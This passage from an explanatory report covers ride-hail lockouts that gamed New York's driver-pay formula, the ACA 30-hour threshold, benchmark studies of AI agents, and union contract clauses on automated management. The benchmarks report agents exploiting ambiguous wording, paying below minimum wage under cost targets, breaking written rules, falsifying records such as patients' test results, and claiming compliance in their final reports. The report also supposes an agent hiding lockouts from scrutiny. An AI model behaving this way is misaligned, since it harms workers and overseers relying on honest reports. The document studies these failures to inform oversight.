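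Suppose drivers are logged in for 100 hours, carry passengers for 50 of them, and earn basic rates of $30 per passenger hour before the adjustment for utilisation. Utilisation is 0.50, so each passenger hour pays $30 ÷ 0.50, or $60, and the total is $3,000, which is $30 per logged-in hour. If the companies lock drivers out of the app for 15 of the idle hours, utilisation rises to 50 ÷ 85, or about 0.59. Each passenger hour then pays $51, and the total for the same trips falls by 15% to $2,550. Pay per logged-in hour is still $30, as the formula intends, but drivers lose because the 15 hours they spend in their cars waiting to log back in are not counted.

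The actual rule was a little more complicated and easier to exploit. Each January the commission calculated utilisation for the previous year. To set pay from March, it used that figure if it was below 53%, and 58% otherwise.

| Idle hours locked out | Measured utilisation | Rate applied the next year | Minimum pay for the same trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | $3,000 |
| 5 | 52.6% | 52.6% | $2,850 |
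| 6 | 53.2% | 58.0% | $2,586 |
| 15 | 58.8% | 58.0% | $2,586 |

Each of the first five hours of lockout saves the companies $30, the sixth saves $264, and the next nine save nothing. The largest possible cut is therefore about 14% rather than 15%, but the companies need to lock drivers out for only six hours in every hundred to achieve it.

The formula's jump to 58% utilisation cost drivers money even without lockouts. From May 2023 to April 2024, before the lockouts began, actual utilisation was 53.3%. Dividing by 58% instead, the formula covered only about 92% of drivers' logged-in time.

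### The lockouts of 2024

Uber began locking drivers out of its app in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Both companies had done the same in 2019. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, put average utilisation at 51% for the year so far. If that rate had lasted all year, it would have triggered a pay rise of almost 14% the following March.

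Lung, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected reports from more than 800 drivers for Bloomberg's *How Uber and Lyft Used a Loophole to Deny NYC Drivers Millions*. Lockouts from the apps came without warning, lasted from minutes to hours, and occurred at almost every hour of the day. One driver was locked out of Uber for three of the five hours he was on the road, and out of Lyft for all five. Uber told drivers in its app that "TLC rules force us to limit access", although the rules did not require this. The reporters estimated that the companies could save tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

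Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts* says that drivers sent in their reports through a WhatsApp tool, so those with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. The companies also objected that the estimate ignored the customers they would lose if higher driver pay led to higher fares. But both companies admitted to the lockouts, and Uber's spokesperson agreed that they "are horrible", so neither point casts doubt on whether they happened.

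Uber said that it restricted access when demand was low, and that drivers on average earned more, spent more time online and made more trips during the restrictions than a year earlier (West Hawaii Today, 2024). This could be true even if many drivers were worse off, because minimum pay had risen by 3.49% in March and hours spent waiting to get into the app do not count as time online.

The companies' main explanation was that the city used a single utilisation rate for the whole industry. Uber told Gonzalez and Singh that it met the 53% requirement on its own, but that Lyft brought the industry average below it, so Uber had to raise its own rate to compensate. The shared rate did create a problem, because when one company locks drivers out, they log in to the other's app, which then has more idle drivers and a reason to start lockouts too. This explains why the companies wanted higher utilisation,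 but they could instead have accepted the higher pay.

In July 2024 New York City negotiated a deal with Uber and Lyft. Uber would end its lockouts by early September as long as Lyft kept its utilisation at 50% or more, Lyft would "minimize" its lockouts, and both would stop taking on new drivers. The drivers' union complained that the deal did not compensate drivers for lost income. *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that an Uber driver in Queens was locked out again on the day after Labor Day.

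The companies appear to have reached the utilisation rate they needed. The commission kept dividing by 58% until the end of July 2025, which under the old rule implies that utilisation for 2024 as a whole had reached 53%.

### What the city repaired

The commission adopted new rules in June 2025, which took effect on 1 August. They fix utilisation at 53.3% for the payment per minute and 68.5% for the payment per mile, because drivers carry passengers for a larger share of their miles than of their time. The commission calculated both figures from the last twelve months without lockouts. Changing them requires a new rulemaking with public comment, so a lockout no longer automatically lowers the next year's pay.

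The rules also restrict lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, and each failure carries a $500 fine. The rules make exceptions for drivers who break the company's own policies, for instance by declining too many trips. Companies could use these exceptions to keep locking drivers out, because they write the policies, but they must now also report the reason for every restriction, including "supply management".

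A fixed rate removes the reward for lockouts, but also the reward for keeping drivers busy. If waiting times grow, pay will not rise to compensate until the commission notices and completes another rulemaking.

The reform also changed which trips pay well. The commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that in August 2025 the minimum per minute rose from 60.5 to 65.9 cents, while the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241. For the commission's standard trip of 7.5 miles in 30 minutes, the minimum rose about 1%, from $28.76 to $29.08. For a 15-mile trip in the same time, it fell from $39.36 to $38.39. The new minimum is lower than the old one for trips that average more than about 19 miles an hour, so the reform, which was meant to protect drivers, slightly reduced the minimum for those who mostly make fast, long trips. The commission describes the reform as a 5% increase over the 2024 rates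 for the standard trip, including an inflation adjustment.

The lockouts seem to have stopped by 2026. Uber had said it expected no more, and the commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) discusses them in the past tense, as a way "to circumvent the minimum pay rules". Median weekly earnings before expenses ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 over the preceding year. They had been similar since 2021, with a modest recent rise. In March, an inflation adjustment raised the minimum for the standard trip to about $30.05, as announced in *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026).

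Disputes have moved to related rules. In July 2026 a federal judge blocked a separate New York City law that required notice before a company removed a driver from its app (Insurance Journal, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*, 2026). The judge thought the law helped only a small fraction of drivers while severely impairing the companies' contracts. The lockout rules protect far more people, so the same reasoning may not apply to them. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that large delivery companies and intermediaries are undercutting the city's separate minimum pay for delivery workers.

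### The thirtieth hour

The Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, requires employers with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time workers to offer affordable insurance to employees who average 30 hours a week or more, normally measured over 12 months. In 2016, an employer that offered none could owe $2,160 a year for each full-time employee after the first 30. At such an employer, a program that minimises labour costs would rarely move a worker on $16 an hour from 29 to 30 hours a week, because the change would add $832 in annual wages and $2,160 in penalties, or about $58 for each additional hour worked.

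Some employers clearly responded to the requirement before it took effect. By September 2014, the newspaper Investor's Business Daily had listed 450 employers, claiming "strong proof" that they had cut hours or kept new staff below 30 hours. The list doesn't show how common the practice was, and studies measuring it have produced conflicting results.

Moriya, Selden and Simon found no overall increase in part-time work in national survey data. California Healthline's *Few Businesses Shifted Full-Time Workers to Part Time in Wake of ACA* reports that the probability of working 25 to 29 hours stayed about the same and the probability of working 30 to 34 did not fall. The probability of working 25 to 29 hours rose by 0.18 percentage points from 2013 to 2014, but this continued a trend that predated the law, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Affordable Care Act Hasn't Led To More Part-Timers*.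 Mathur, Slavov and Strain compared people just below and just above the threshold in the most exposed industries and also found no effect, though with wide margins of error.

By contrast, Even and Macpherson (2016) found in *The Affordable Care Act and the Growth of Involuntary Part-Time Employment* that more people were working part-time against their wishes in 2015 than economic conditions predicted. The number had grown most in occupations where few people had insurance through their employer.

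Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2022), in *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment*, offer a good explanation for the disagreement. At most 5% of the workforce held jobs that the requirement newly covered. If employers moved a fifth of those people below 30 hours, the national share of part-time workers would rise by at most one percentage point, which a national study can easily miss. They therefore focused on shops, hotels and restaurants, and used Hawaii as the comparison. Hawaii has required employers to insure anyone working more than 20 hours a week since 1974, so the new federal rule should have changed little there.

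They estimate that the law pushed 500,000 to 700,000 people in these industries into short-hours jobs when they wanted full-time work. That is 17% to 24% of those whose hours were at risk, but less than half of one percent of all American workers. The study's weakness is that it relies on one small state, so anything else that changed in Hawaii's hotels and restaurants in those years would distort the estimate. Still, the studies that found little effect could not rule out an effect of this size among the people most exposed, so employers probably did hold hours down, in a few industries and for a minority of vulnerable staff.

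The threshold for firms had a similar effect. *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, based on a survey of 745 small businesses, estimates that 28,000 to 50,000 businesses nationwide kept their staff below the equivalent of 50 full-time workers because of the law.

Unlike New York, the federal government has not fixed its formula. It delayed the requirement, but the threshold was still 30 hours when *Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance for Workers in the Hourly Service Sector* (Aboulafia and Schneider, 2025) examined who remains uninsured. The paper points to short hours, small franchises that fall under the 50-worker limit, and staff who leave before they qualify. An earlier study in Hawaii found that employers relied more on staff with very short hours as insurance became more expensive, which suggests that a lower threshold would only move the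 problem to workers with shorter hours.

Removing the step would work better. If an employer had to contribute $72 a year towards insurance for each hour in a worker's week, it would still pay $2,160 for a 30-hour worker, but the thirtieth hour would cost no more than the twenty-ninth. A union could negotiate benefits in this form. It would also need to consider the incentives its other clauses create, because Dillender and colleagues note that union contracts may stop an employer from recovering the cost of insurance through lower wages, which makes cutting hours more attractive.

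### Who found the gap

In New York, people chose to use lockouts, which software then applied to tens of thousands of drivers. Senior management knew about the lockouts and defended them. Lyft's chief policy officer, Jeremy Bird, wrote to the commission in June 2024 that the company disliked the practice and that none of its product managers wanted to build "a product that makes driving more challenging". The letter doesn't show who first proposed lockouts, but both companies already knew the tactic because they had used it in 2019.

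Three of the largest American unions had already described the 30-hour workaround in a letter to congressional leaders in July 2013, well before the requirement took effect. The newspaper compiled its list from official documents and accounts from employers, which suggests that senior management made many of the decisions and left line managers to keep each person's hours under the limit.

Software makes these workarounds much easier. Alexander's *The Hacking of Employment Law* describes scheduling programs that identify employees close to a costly threshold, such as the 40 hours after which overtime is due. The employer sends them home and calls in others at the last minute. This is lawful, and the program did not discover the tactic, since a person specified which threshold to monitor. But the harm spreads to the replacements, who have to arrange childcare at short notice and whom the overtime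 rule was never meant to protect.

None of these accounts shows software finding a workaround unprompted. An AI agent could do so if, like Uber's and Lyft's managers, it knew the formula, controlled one of its inputs, and had an objective that extended far enough into the future. Lockouts in the summer of 2024 could lower the minimum only from March 2025, so a program minimising that week's costs would have had no reason to order them, while an agent responsible for the next year's budget would.

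Such an agent might also be harder to catch. The companies locked drivers out often enough to bring hundreds of them to City Hall. An agent that had worked out the table above would limit lockouts to six hours in a hundred, and could spread them so thinly that each driver saw only what looked like an occasional fault in the app. There might also be no letter for journalists to obtain. A union would therefore want the employer to keep a record of the options the agent considered, and to have a named manager approve any change in who may work, and when, that affects a pay formula.

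Because people could see both gaps in advance, negotiators can look for similar ones without special software. They can list every number in a draft formula and mark those the employer controls, then look for steps where a small change in one of those numbers produces a large saving. Both checks would have identified logged-in time in New York's formula.

In the fifteen months between the first lockouts of 2024 and the new rules, the drivers' union could only protest and lobby. Under a collective agreement, it could have filed a grievance in the first week, argued that a driver waiting for the app to reopen was available for work, and claimed back pay.

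## Tests of AI models on loopholes, rules and business targets

A scheduling program follows every rule coded into it but has no information about what the rules are for, which is why the café's program split a barista's day around a ten-minute gap. A language model, the kind of AI system behind agents such as Luna and Mona, can read the clause on breaks and correctly explain that it exists to give people a rest. But unlike the scheduling program, it can also ignore the clause.

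Since 2025, researchers have measured how often this happens in invented workplaces. None of the tests described here used a collective agreement, but some involve pay, hiring, or rules that the person giving the orders cannot waive.

### Three ways to apply an agreement to an agent

The simplest way to apply a collective agreement to an agent is to include its text in the agent's instructions. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes writing such instructions like a contract, with fixed headings for what the agent may do, what evidence it needs and when a person must approve. For a café, the instructions might let the agent draft a roster but require a manager to approve every late change.

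Liu tested contract-like instructions with eight models on fifteen invented tasks in sales, finance and code review, and had other models score the results. These instructions scored higher than brief instructions or none at all on every model. Compared with ordinary prose containing similar information, they scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two. A union therefore has little reason to rewrite its agreement in a special format, as long as the agent receives the content. In a separate test with simulated tools, written instructions usually made models attempt fewer high-risk actions, but the effect varied by model. Liu concludes that the text can state the intended behaviour, but separate controls determine which actions are possible.

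Those controls are the second way. A separate program checks what the agent does and blocks whatever the agreement forbids. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, offer a machine-readable contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

The contract specifies the inputs the agent receives, the outputs it must deliver, the skills it may use, the resources it may consume, its time limit, the conditions for success, and the events that end the contract. Each resource i has a budget bᵢ, and a monitor ends the contract when the agent's consumption cᵢ reaches that budget. Some clauses in a collective agreement would fit this form. For example, if the parties allow five late changes a week, the program can treat each change as one unit of a resource with a budget of five.

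But Ye and Tan designed their contract to protect whoever pays for the agent. Their opening example is an engineering team that was billed $47,000 after two of its agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The contract has no provision for the consent of the staff an agent manages. If the contract ended automatically, it could also leave the café without a roster on a Saturday morning, so a person would have to be ready to take over.

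*StaffPro* (2025) describes a staffing agent that splits the work between a language model and a conventional scheduler. The scheduler ensures that the roster meets the constraints, because simply asking the model for a schedule "would hardly produce good results". It can enforce only constraints that somebody has put into a form it supports, so it will still accept the ten-minute gap unless a constraint forbids it. It also cannot stop the agent from pressing a barista by telephone to volunteer for a change.

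The third way is to train the model itself to keep rules. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, want models trained to treat rules as limits on which plans are available, rather than as penalties to weigh against a target. Training could help in situations that no clause covers. But developers train one model for a huge number of customers, while an agreement may apply to a single firm for two years, so they can more easily train a model to keep agreements in general than to keep the terms of a particular one. That general tendency may also change when the employer moves to a new model.

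An employer could use all three methods together. The separate program would enforce whatever it can count, the text would explain each clause's purpose, and training would make the model more likely to respect both.

### Choosing the convenient reading

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what models do when an instruction has two readings and one suits the model's goal. In one experiment, they told the model to comply with the user's requests but also to keep as many of its objects (such as gold rings) as it could. The user then asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object, and it did so even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked it whether the user wanted one or more than one, it answered correctly every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, while Claude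 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more.

The arrangement resembles an employer's agent dealing with staff. If the employer sets the goal and tells the agent to honour reasonable requests, a barista who asks for "some" Saturdays off might get only one.

A second experiment used rules that combine "and" with "or". Suppose an agreement promises extra pay for work "on a Sunday and after 10 p.m. or on a public holiday", and a barista works at noon on a holiday that falls on a Wednesday. If the first two conditions belong together, the holiday alone earns her the extra pay. If the last two belong together, the work must also fall on a Sunday, so she gets no extra pay. A scheduling program would apply its programmer's chosen reading to every case, but a model could pick whichever reading costs the employer less each time.

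Choi and colleagues tested whether models switch between readings of a rule to get a better result. They gave the models each rule twice with the payoffs reversed, so that sticking to one reading would produce an average result. In a card game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best by switching, although it fell far short of exploiting every opportunity. When the facts left only one possible result, the larger models applied the rule correctly more than nine times in ten. The results of the same test with tax rules are harder to interpret because many models treated lower taxes as the government's preference.

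Switching would weaken a union's argument from past practice, because arbitrators look for the same response to the same circumstances. It would also show clearly in the pay records, because two baristas would have received different pay for identical shifts.

The models were also tested on stories that other researchers had written for a study of people. In one, a character is asked for "some paper" in the printer and could comply by adding a single sheet. People's use of such loopholes depends on whether a boss, a colleague or a subordinate makes the request, but the models' answers showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The tests put single questions to models that are now old, and a bad answer had no consequences. They show that a model can interpret a request correctly and still exploit its wording, but not how often a current agent would do so at work.

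### A cost target and a minimum wage

The test closest to an employer's use of an agent is in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026). Eight models were given economic jobs, including setting wages for new staff in a city with a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month. In some cases the model had only a cost target. In others, someone else, such as a manager, pressed it to pay less, or the user asked outright for illegal pay. In a longer version of 30 rounds, the cost target fell every ten rounds until it reached 2,200 yuan.

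The table shows how many of each model's pay decisions were below the legal minimum, leaving out cases in which it took no action.

| Model | Cost target only | Another person presses | User asks for illegal pay | Last ten rounds, target below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 96% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
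| o3-mini | 3% | 19% | 100% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 25% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2% | 25% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 77% | 100% | 67% |

With an ordinary cost target, seven of the eight models almost always paid at least the minimum. Most complied when the user asked them to break the law. GLM-5 did better than that column suggests, because it took no action in 71% of such cases and paid illegal wages in about 17% of all of them.

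The longer version isolates the effect of the target. No model underpaid anyone in the first twenty rounds, or at any point in matching runs where the target did not change. Five models underpaid once they could no longer meet the target legally. A scheduling program in that position would report that no valid solution exists. A union could therefore ask for a clause that bars management from giving an agent targets it can meet only by breaking the agreement, and requires the agent to report any conflict to a person.

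A model that kept one rule did not always keep another. GPT-5.4 never paid below the minimum in the 30-round test, but in a similar test with investments it exceeded a legal limit in every decision once its profit target required it. User requests also had the opposite effect in the investment tests. In single decisions about the same kind of limit, all eight models refused to exceed it when the user asked them to, while two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a profit target.

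The wage violations were possible because the software accepted any number the model entered. A separate program that rejected wages below 2,320 yuan would have stopped all of them. A conventional check like this is the best way to enforce clauses that come down to a single number.

Such a check tests only whether pay meets the required figure. In one case, an invented technology company planned to pay night-shift workers 2,180 yuan during probation and 2,380 afterwards, plus a night allowance of 250. Qwen2.5-7B raised the probation wage to exactly 2,320. It set the later wage at 2,570, which it explained as 2,320 plus the allowance, so basic pay no longer rose after probation. Ling and colleagues scored this as compliant, correctly under their rule. An agreement with a clause on pay rises would need a second check to cover that clause.

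### A rule in a document

A manager's orders normally reach an agent directly, while a collective agreement may be one of many documents on the company's system. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, each gave the agent a task it could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. The user giving the order had no authority to waive the rule.

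The researchers ran twelve openly available models on two versions of each scenario. In one the user stated the rule, and in the other it appeared only in an internal document to which the task pointed. They also compared a plain request with one that told the agent to continue until it had finished, and prompted it again whenever it stopped early. These are the average shares of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

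| | User states the rule | Rule is in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Agent told to keep going | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The agents seldom overlooked the document. In 98.3% of the cases where they were told to keep going and broke a rule in a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they used any work tool. The researchers used another AI model to examine a sample of 98 cases, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down first. The agents usually justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal.

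This failure differs from Luna's, which came from not looking up the handbook. An agent that remembers the agreement perfectly may still rank it below the manager's latest order. Putting the main clauses in the agent's direct instructions looks like an easy improvement, but the test involved one rule at a time and an agreement may have hundreds.

The models most often broke rules by using an emergency option in circumstances it was not meant for. Collective agreements often need such options too, for example to cover sudden illness. A union would want a person, not the agent, to decide what counts as an emergency.

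It would also want its own access to the records. For each of the six models that most often broke rules in documents, the agent admitted the violation in its final report in at most 9 of the 19 or 20 runs examined. In some reports, the agent said it had complied.

Every scenario forced a choice between the task and the rule, everyone who could have approved an exception was away, and the agent could not ask a colleague. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an agent would break an agreement in a normal week. An employer could remove much of this pressure by giving the agent somebody to ask. Results also varied widely between models. When the rules were in documents and the agent was told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of them and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

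### Meeting the target on paper

Li and colleagues examined what agents do when a performance figure depends on records they can change. Their 40 scenarios include a hiring assistant and a transport system that must balance safety against efficiency. In each, the agent has instructions to respect ethical and legal limits but also has a target to meet. Some checks are deliberately weak, such as one that confirms a safety log exists but not that its contents are true.

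Four AI models judged the results. Across twelve models, the share of runs with intentional misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models reached at least 25%. The rate was 42% in the hiring scenario and 29% in the transport scenario. Some agents exploited a weak check, while others falsified the data it used. One agent, recruiting patients for a medical trial, found too few who qualified and changed the test results of 25 others.

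A safety log that merely exists has the same defect as the ticked consent boxes in Seattle. An agent with an overtime target and permission to edit timesheets would have a similar opportunity to meet its target by changing the records.

Explaining the rules more clearly may not prevent this, because the models recognised most of their own misconduct as unethical when the researchers later asked them to judge it (between 61% and 96%, depending on the model). The setting also had a large effect. Models manipulated results in 66.7% of runs when preparing them for a journal, but in only 4.5% when preparing very similar results for a grant renewal. An agent that behaves well in a test about hotel rosters could therefore behave differently in a hospital.

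The researchers warn that the scenarios are a stress test, and no human checked the AI judges' scores. At least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs, but they could all miss the same problems.

### Whether newer models do better

The best results show that an agent can pursue a business target without routinely breaking rules to reach it. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in 80 runs, although with only 40 scenarios its true failure rate could be as high as about 9% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke far fewer rules in the economic tests than most other models.

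Progress from one version to the next is less regular. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found less misconduct in five and more in four. Only two of these changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. The misconduct rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. In three other families, the average severity of misconduct clearly fell.

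A more capable model can behave better or worse than a less capable one. The larger of two Qwen models was more likely to recognise that a target conflicted with a patient's safety and refuse to meet it. But the larger of two gpt-oss models misbehaved more often than the smaller, partly because it inspected its tools more thoroughly and found settings it could change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these tests. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but the ranking of causes may stay accurate for longer than the ranking of models. An employer should repeat the tests before replacing its agent's model, and a union could make this a condition of using the agent.

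Developers are also changing what they ask of their models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, but OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. The document states aims and does not measure how well any model meets them. Models that meet them should exploit fewer accidental gaps in their users' instructions.

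### Whose intent counts

A collective agreement has two sides, but normally only the employer gives the agent orders. In many cases, an agent that is faithful to the employer would still help workers. An employer that signed an agreement in good faith doesn't want its agent to break it, and would rather hear that a target is impossible than face hundreds of grievances. A faithful agent would also not hide a violation from the employer.

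The ten-minute gap is different because an agent that understands the café's owner perfectly has no reason to close it if the owner is glad to save the cost of a paid break. The agent might even infer that the owner would welcome more such gaps but would prefer not to ask for them. The wage test shows the danger most clearly, because the models that followed the user's wishes most closely paid the least legal wages.

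A developer's other principles could partly protect the barista. But a model that would refuse to help injure someone may not classify two short shifts as harmful, and unions bargain over cases like these.

The parties could instead agree on the purpose of each clause and state it in the agent's standing instructions. Neither side could change that statement alone. For the clause on breaks, they might write that nobody should work most of a day without a proper rest. An agent could then recognise, much as an arbitrator would, that a ten-minute gap defeats the clause, although nobody had foreseen it. If the purpose was unclear, the agent would have to ask both sides before acting.

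In the tests, models understood the purpose of a request and exploited loopholes in it anyway, and they often followed a direct order over a written rule. But no test gave a model the joint purpose of two parties with conflicting interests, which might work better than a bare rule. Researchers could test this by having an agent prepare the same rosters with the clause alone, with the clause and its purpose, and with both plus pressure from the owner to cut costs. They would then count the rosters that kept to the wording but defeated the purpose.

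### A workforce that can object

In almost all of these tests, the people affected never respond, whether by refusing an illegal wage, comparing payslips or calling a union steward. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real dispute. It simulates a company and three workers, who can negotiate, sue, protest and strike. A language model played all of them, as well as the judge and the legislature. The company's goal was to increase its profit and capital over four months.

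One version began with no laws, and the legislature added them in response to the workers' cases. When it closed one gap, the company turned to something the law did not yet cover, as in the café's successive Saturday rosters. The new laws still seem to have helped the workers, whose average welfare score was 67.5, compared with 58.8 in a version that never had laws. The score became steadier once the legislature had dealt with the more common gaps.

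In the version without laws, protests won small concessions that did not last. The company tried to divide the workers by offering bonuses to individuals. It did this eight times in six runs, and in seven of those cases at most one of the three workers kept protesting. An agent that negotiates with each employee separately could use the same tactic on a much larger scale, so a union would want to see every individual offer the agent makes.

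The simulation is weak evidence about real workplaces. Each version had only six runs, and the scores varied by about as much as the averages differed. The model may also have repeated familiar stories about labour disputes from its training text. The welfare score covers only pay, hours, cash and safety spending, so a company that changed its staff's working days every week would have appeared to do them no harm.

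Average welfare was 69.6 when a worker had to pay $200 and lose working time to file a lawsuit, compared with 74.7 when filing was free. The difference is small, but it is consistent with ordinary experience with grievances. If an agent can change a roster in seconds, a barista should be able to challenge the change without giving up a shift.

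## Surveys and texts of union contracts on automated management

European service unions want a right to challenge software's decisions more than any other clause on AI, but few are negotiating one. In a survey by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues (*Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*), 13% of trade unionists were bargaining over a right to overturn automated decisions, and another 68% wanted to. Most of the European and North American contracts that cover management software regulate how an employer introduces it or what data it collects. Very few limit how the software may change a roster.

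### How common the clauses are

The European survey, in which the German political foundation Friedrich Ebert Foundation was a partner, went to unions affiliated to UNI Europa, a service-sector federation, between May and September 2023. The survey drew 148 responses from 32 countries, but only 90 people answered the questions on bargaining. Of these, 20% (about 18 people) knew of an agreement on AI in their organisation or sector, 69% said there was none, and 11% did not know. Officials who were already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Those without an agreement most often said that talks had only just begun (17 answers) or that they had other priorities (12). Seven said that the employer had refused to discuss AI.

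American union members report such clauses more often. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) describes a survey of 1,634 members in January and February 2025. In that survey, 38% said their contract required the employer to do at least one of six things about electronic tracking: give notice of new tools, explain how it will use the data, limit what it collects, give workers access to the data, let them correct it, or let them dispute decisions based on it. Notice was the most common requirement, at 23%, and most members who reported any requirement reported only one or two.

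The 38% is hard to interpret because another 42% did not know whether their contract had such clauses. Only about 20% said it had none of the six. If everyone who reported a clause was right, the true share could be anywhere between 38% and 80%. Hertel-Fernandez overstates the result by writing that a majority of members report lacking these provisions, since most of that majority didn't know.

Some members who reported a clause may also have been wrong. Among members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one clause, compared with 23% for contracts from 2022 and 36% for contracts from 2024 or 2025. Newer contracts would presumably cover newer technology more often. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the pattern arises only because members need time to learn what a contract contains, since it differs from clause to clause. Comparing a sample of answers with the contracts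 would help show how accurate the answers are.

The American questions also concern tracking, so a contract counts if it requires notice of location tracking, but not if it only limits late changes to a roster. The clauses were rare in some industries where workers report a lot of monitoring, such as retail and manufacturing. They were about 7 percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike, and where it had invited members to bargaining sessions. Either practice might help a union win a clause, or might only make members more aware of one.

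Brunnerová and colleagues also analysed 30 agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management, half of them Spanish and eight German. They searched specifically for such agreements, so the counts show what these agreements contain but not how common they are.

| Topic | Number of agreements |
|---|---|
| Training staff or managers to use AI | 22 |
| Involving employees or unions when new technology arrives | 18 |
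| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Compliance with data protection law | 12 |
| Involving employees or unions in data protection | 11 |
| Monitoring workers | 3 |
| Recruitment, organisation of work or assessment | 1 |

The last row covers most of what an agent like Luna does. An employer's software must comply with the ordinary clauses on hours, rest and pay even if the contract doesn't mention AI. But those clauses leave the gaps that the café's program found.

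### What an optimizer could do within the wording

Clauses that limit results are most like the constraints in the café's program. In 2019 the British union GMB and the delivery company Hermes agreed that Hermes would change its automated payment system so that drivers received at least the minimum wage. An optimizer could comply by paying every driver exactly the minimum. If Hermes calculated hourly pay from estimated delivery times, the optimizer could also favour estimates that were too short. Comparing the estimates with the time between each driver's first and last deliveries would reveal this.

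A results clause may also fix one quantity without restricting a related one. Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union agreed to protect current pay and hours when new procedures come in. An optimizer could keep both unchanged while scheduling more deliveries per hour. To detect and prevent this, the union would need figures on deliveries per hour and a limit on them.

Two Spanish agreements deal with messages outside working hours, which the barista in Stockholm complained about. Under a 2021 agreement, the food delivery company Just Eat is "not to communicate with workers outside their working hours", except in exceptional circumstances or to send the weekly schedule. An agent could therefore send the schedule at two in the morning, and if it revised the schedule every night, the exception might cover a message every night. The company and three union federations reached the agreement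 through mediation. Brunnerová and colleagues describe its terms but not how well they have worked.

The 2023–2024 agreement at the research foundation Tekniker instead gives staff "the right not to respond" to messages after work and bars managers from requiring a reply. An agent could comply and still message everyone at midnight, then give the best shifts to whoever answered, because it would not have required a reply. A union with access to both the message log and the following weeks' rosters could expose the pattern by comparing them.

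Limits on data leave a similar gap, because an optimizer can do harm with data it is allowed to use. An employer has good reason to record which shifts people accept. From that record, a rostering program could infer who can't afford to refuse and give them most of the late changes, without collecting anything about their finances. To test for this, the employer could rerun the program without the record. If the barista's late changes moved to other people, the program had been assigning them to her because she had accepted shifts in the past.

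Norway's basic agreement between the main employers' confederation, NHO, and the union confederation LO partly addresses this. Under the 2018–2021 version, monitoring must not "go beyond the necessary scope", and the company has to justify it by the needs of the business and treat employees equally. The company must explain the purpose and practical consequences to staff beforehand, and the two sides must evaluate the monitoring regularly. Either side can ask for a local agreement on how the company uses it. If they can't reach one, they take the case to NHO and LO. The regular evaluation is the most useful part for catching an optimizer, because it examines what the system has done since its introduction. Brunnerová and colleagues present the clause as good practice but report no results from it.

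Other clauses reserve decisions for people. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) wants contracts to guarantee that no employee is subject to a decision made entirely by AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Such a clause would probably have allowed Luna's dismissal of the latecomer, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It would probably also allow 300 roster changes that a manager approved in an hour, at twelve seconds each.

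A log of how often managers reject the software's recommendations would help, but a low rate could also mean the recommendations are good. A better check would be to insert a few recommendations that plainly break the agreement, count how many the manager approves, and cancel them before they affect anyone. Even a careful manager can miss harm that builds up through small decisions. If only dismissals need a human decision, an agent could cut a worker's hours a little each week until she resigned.

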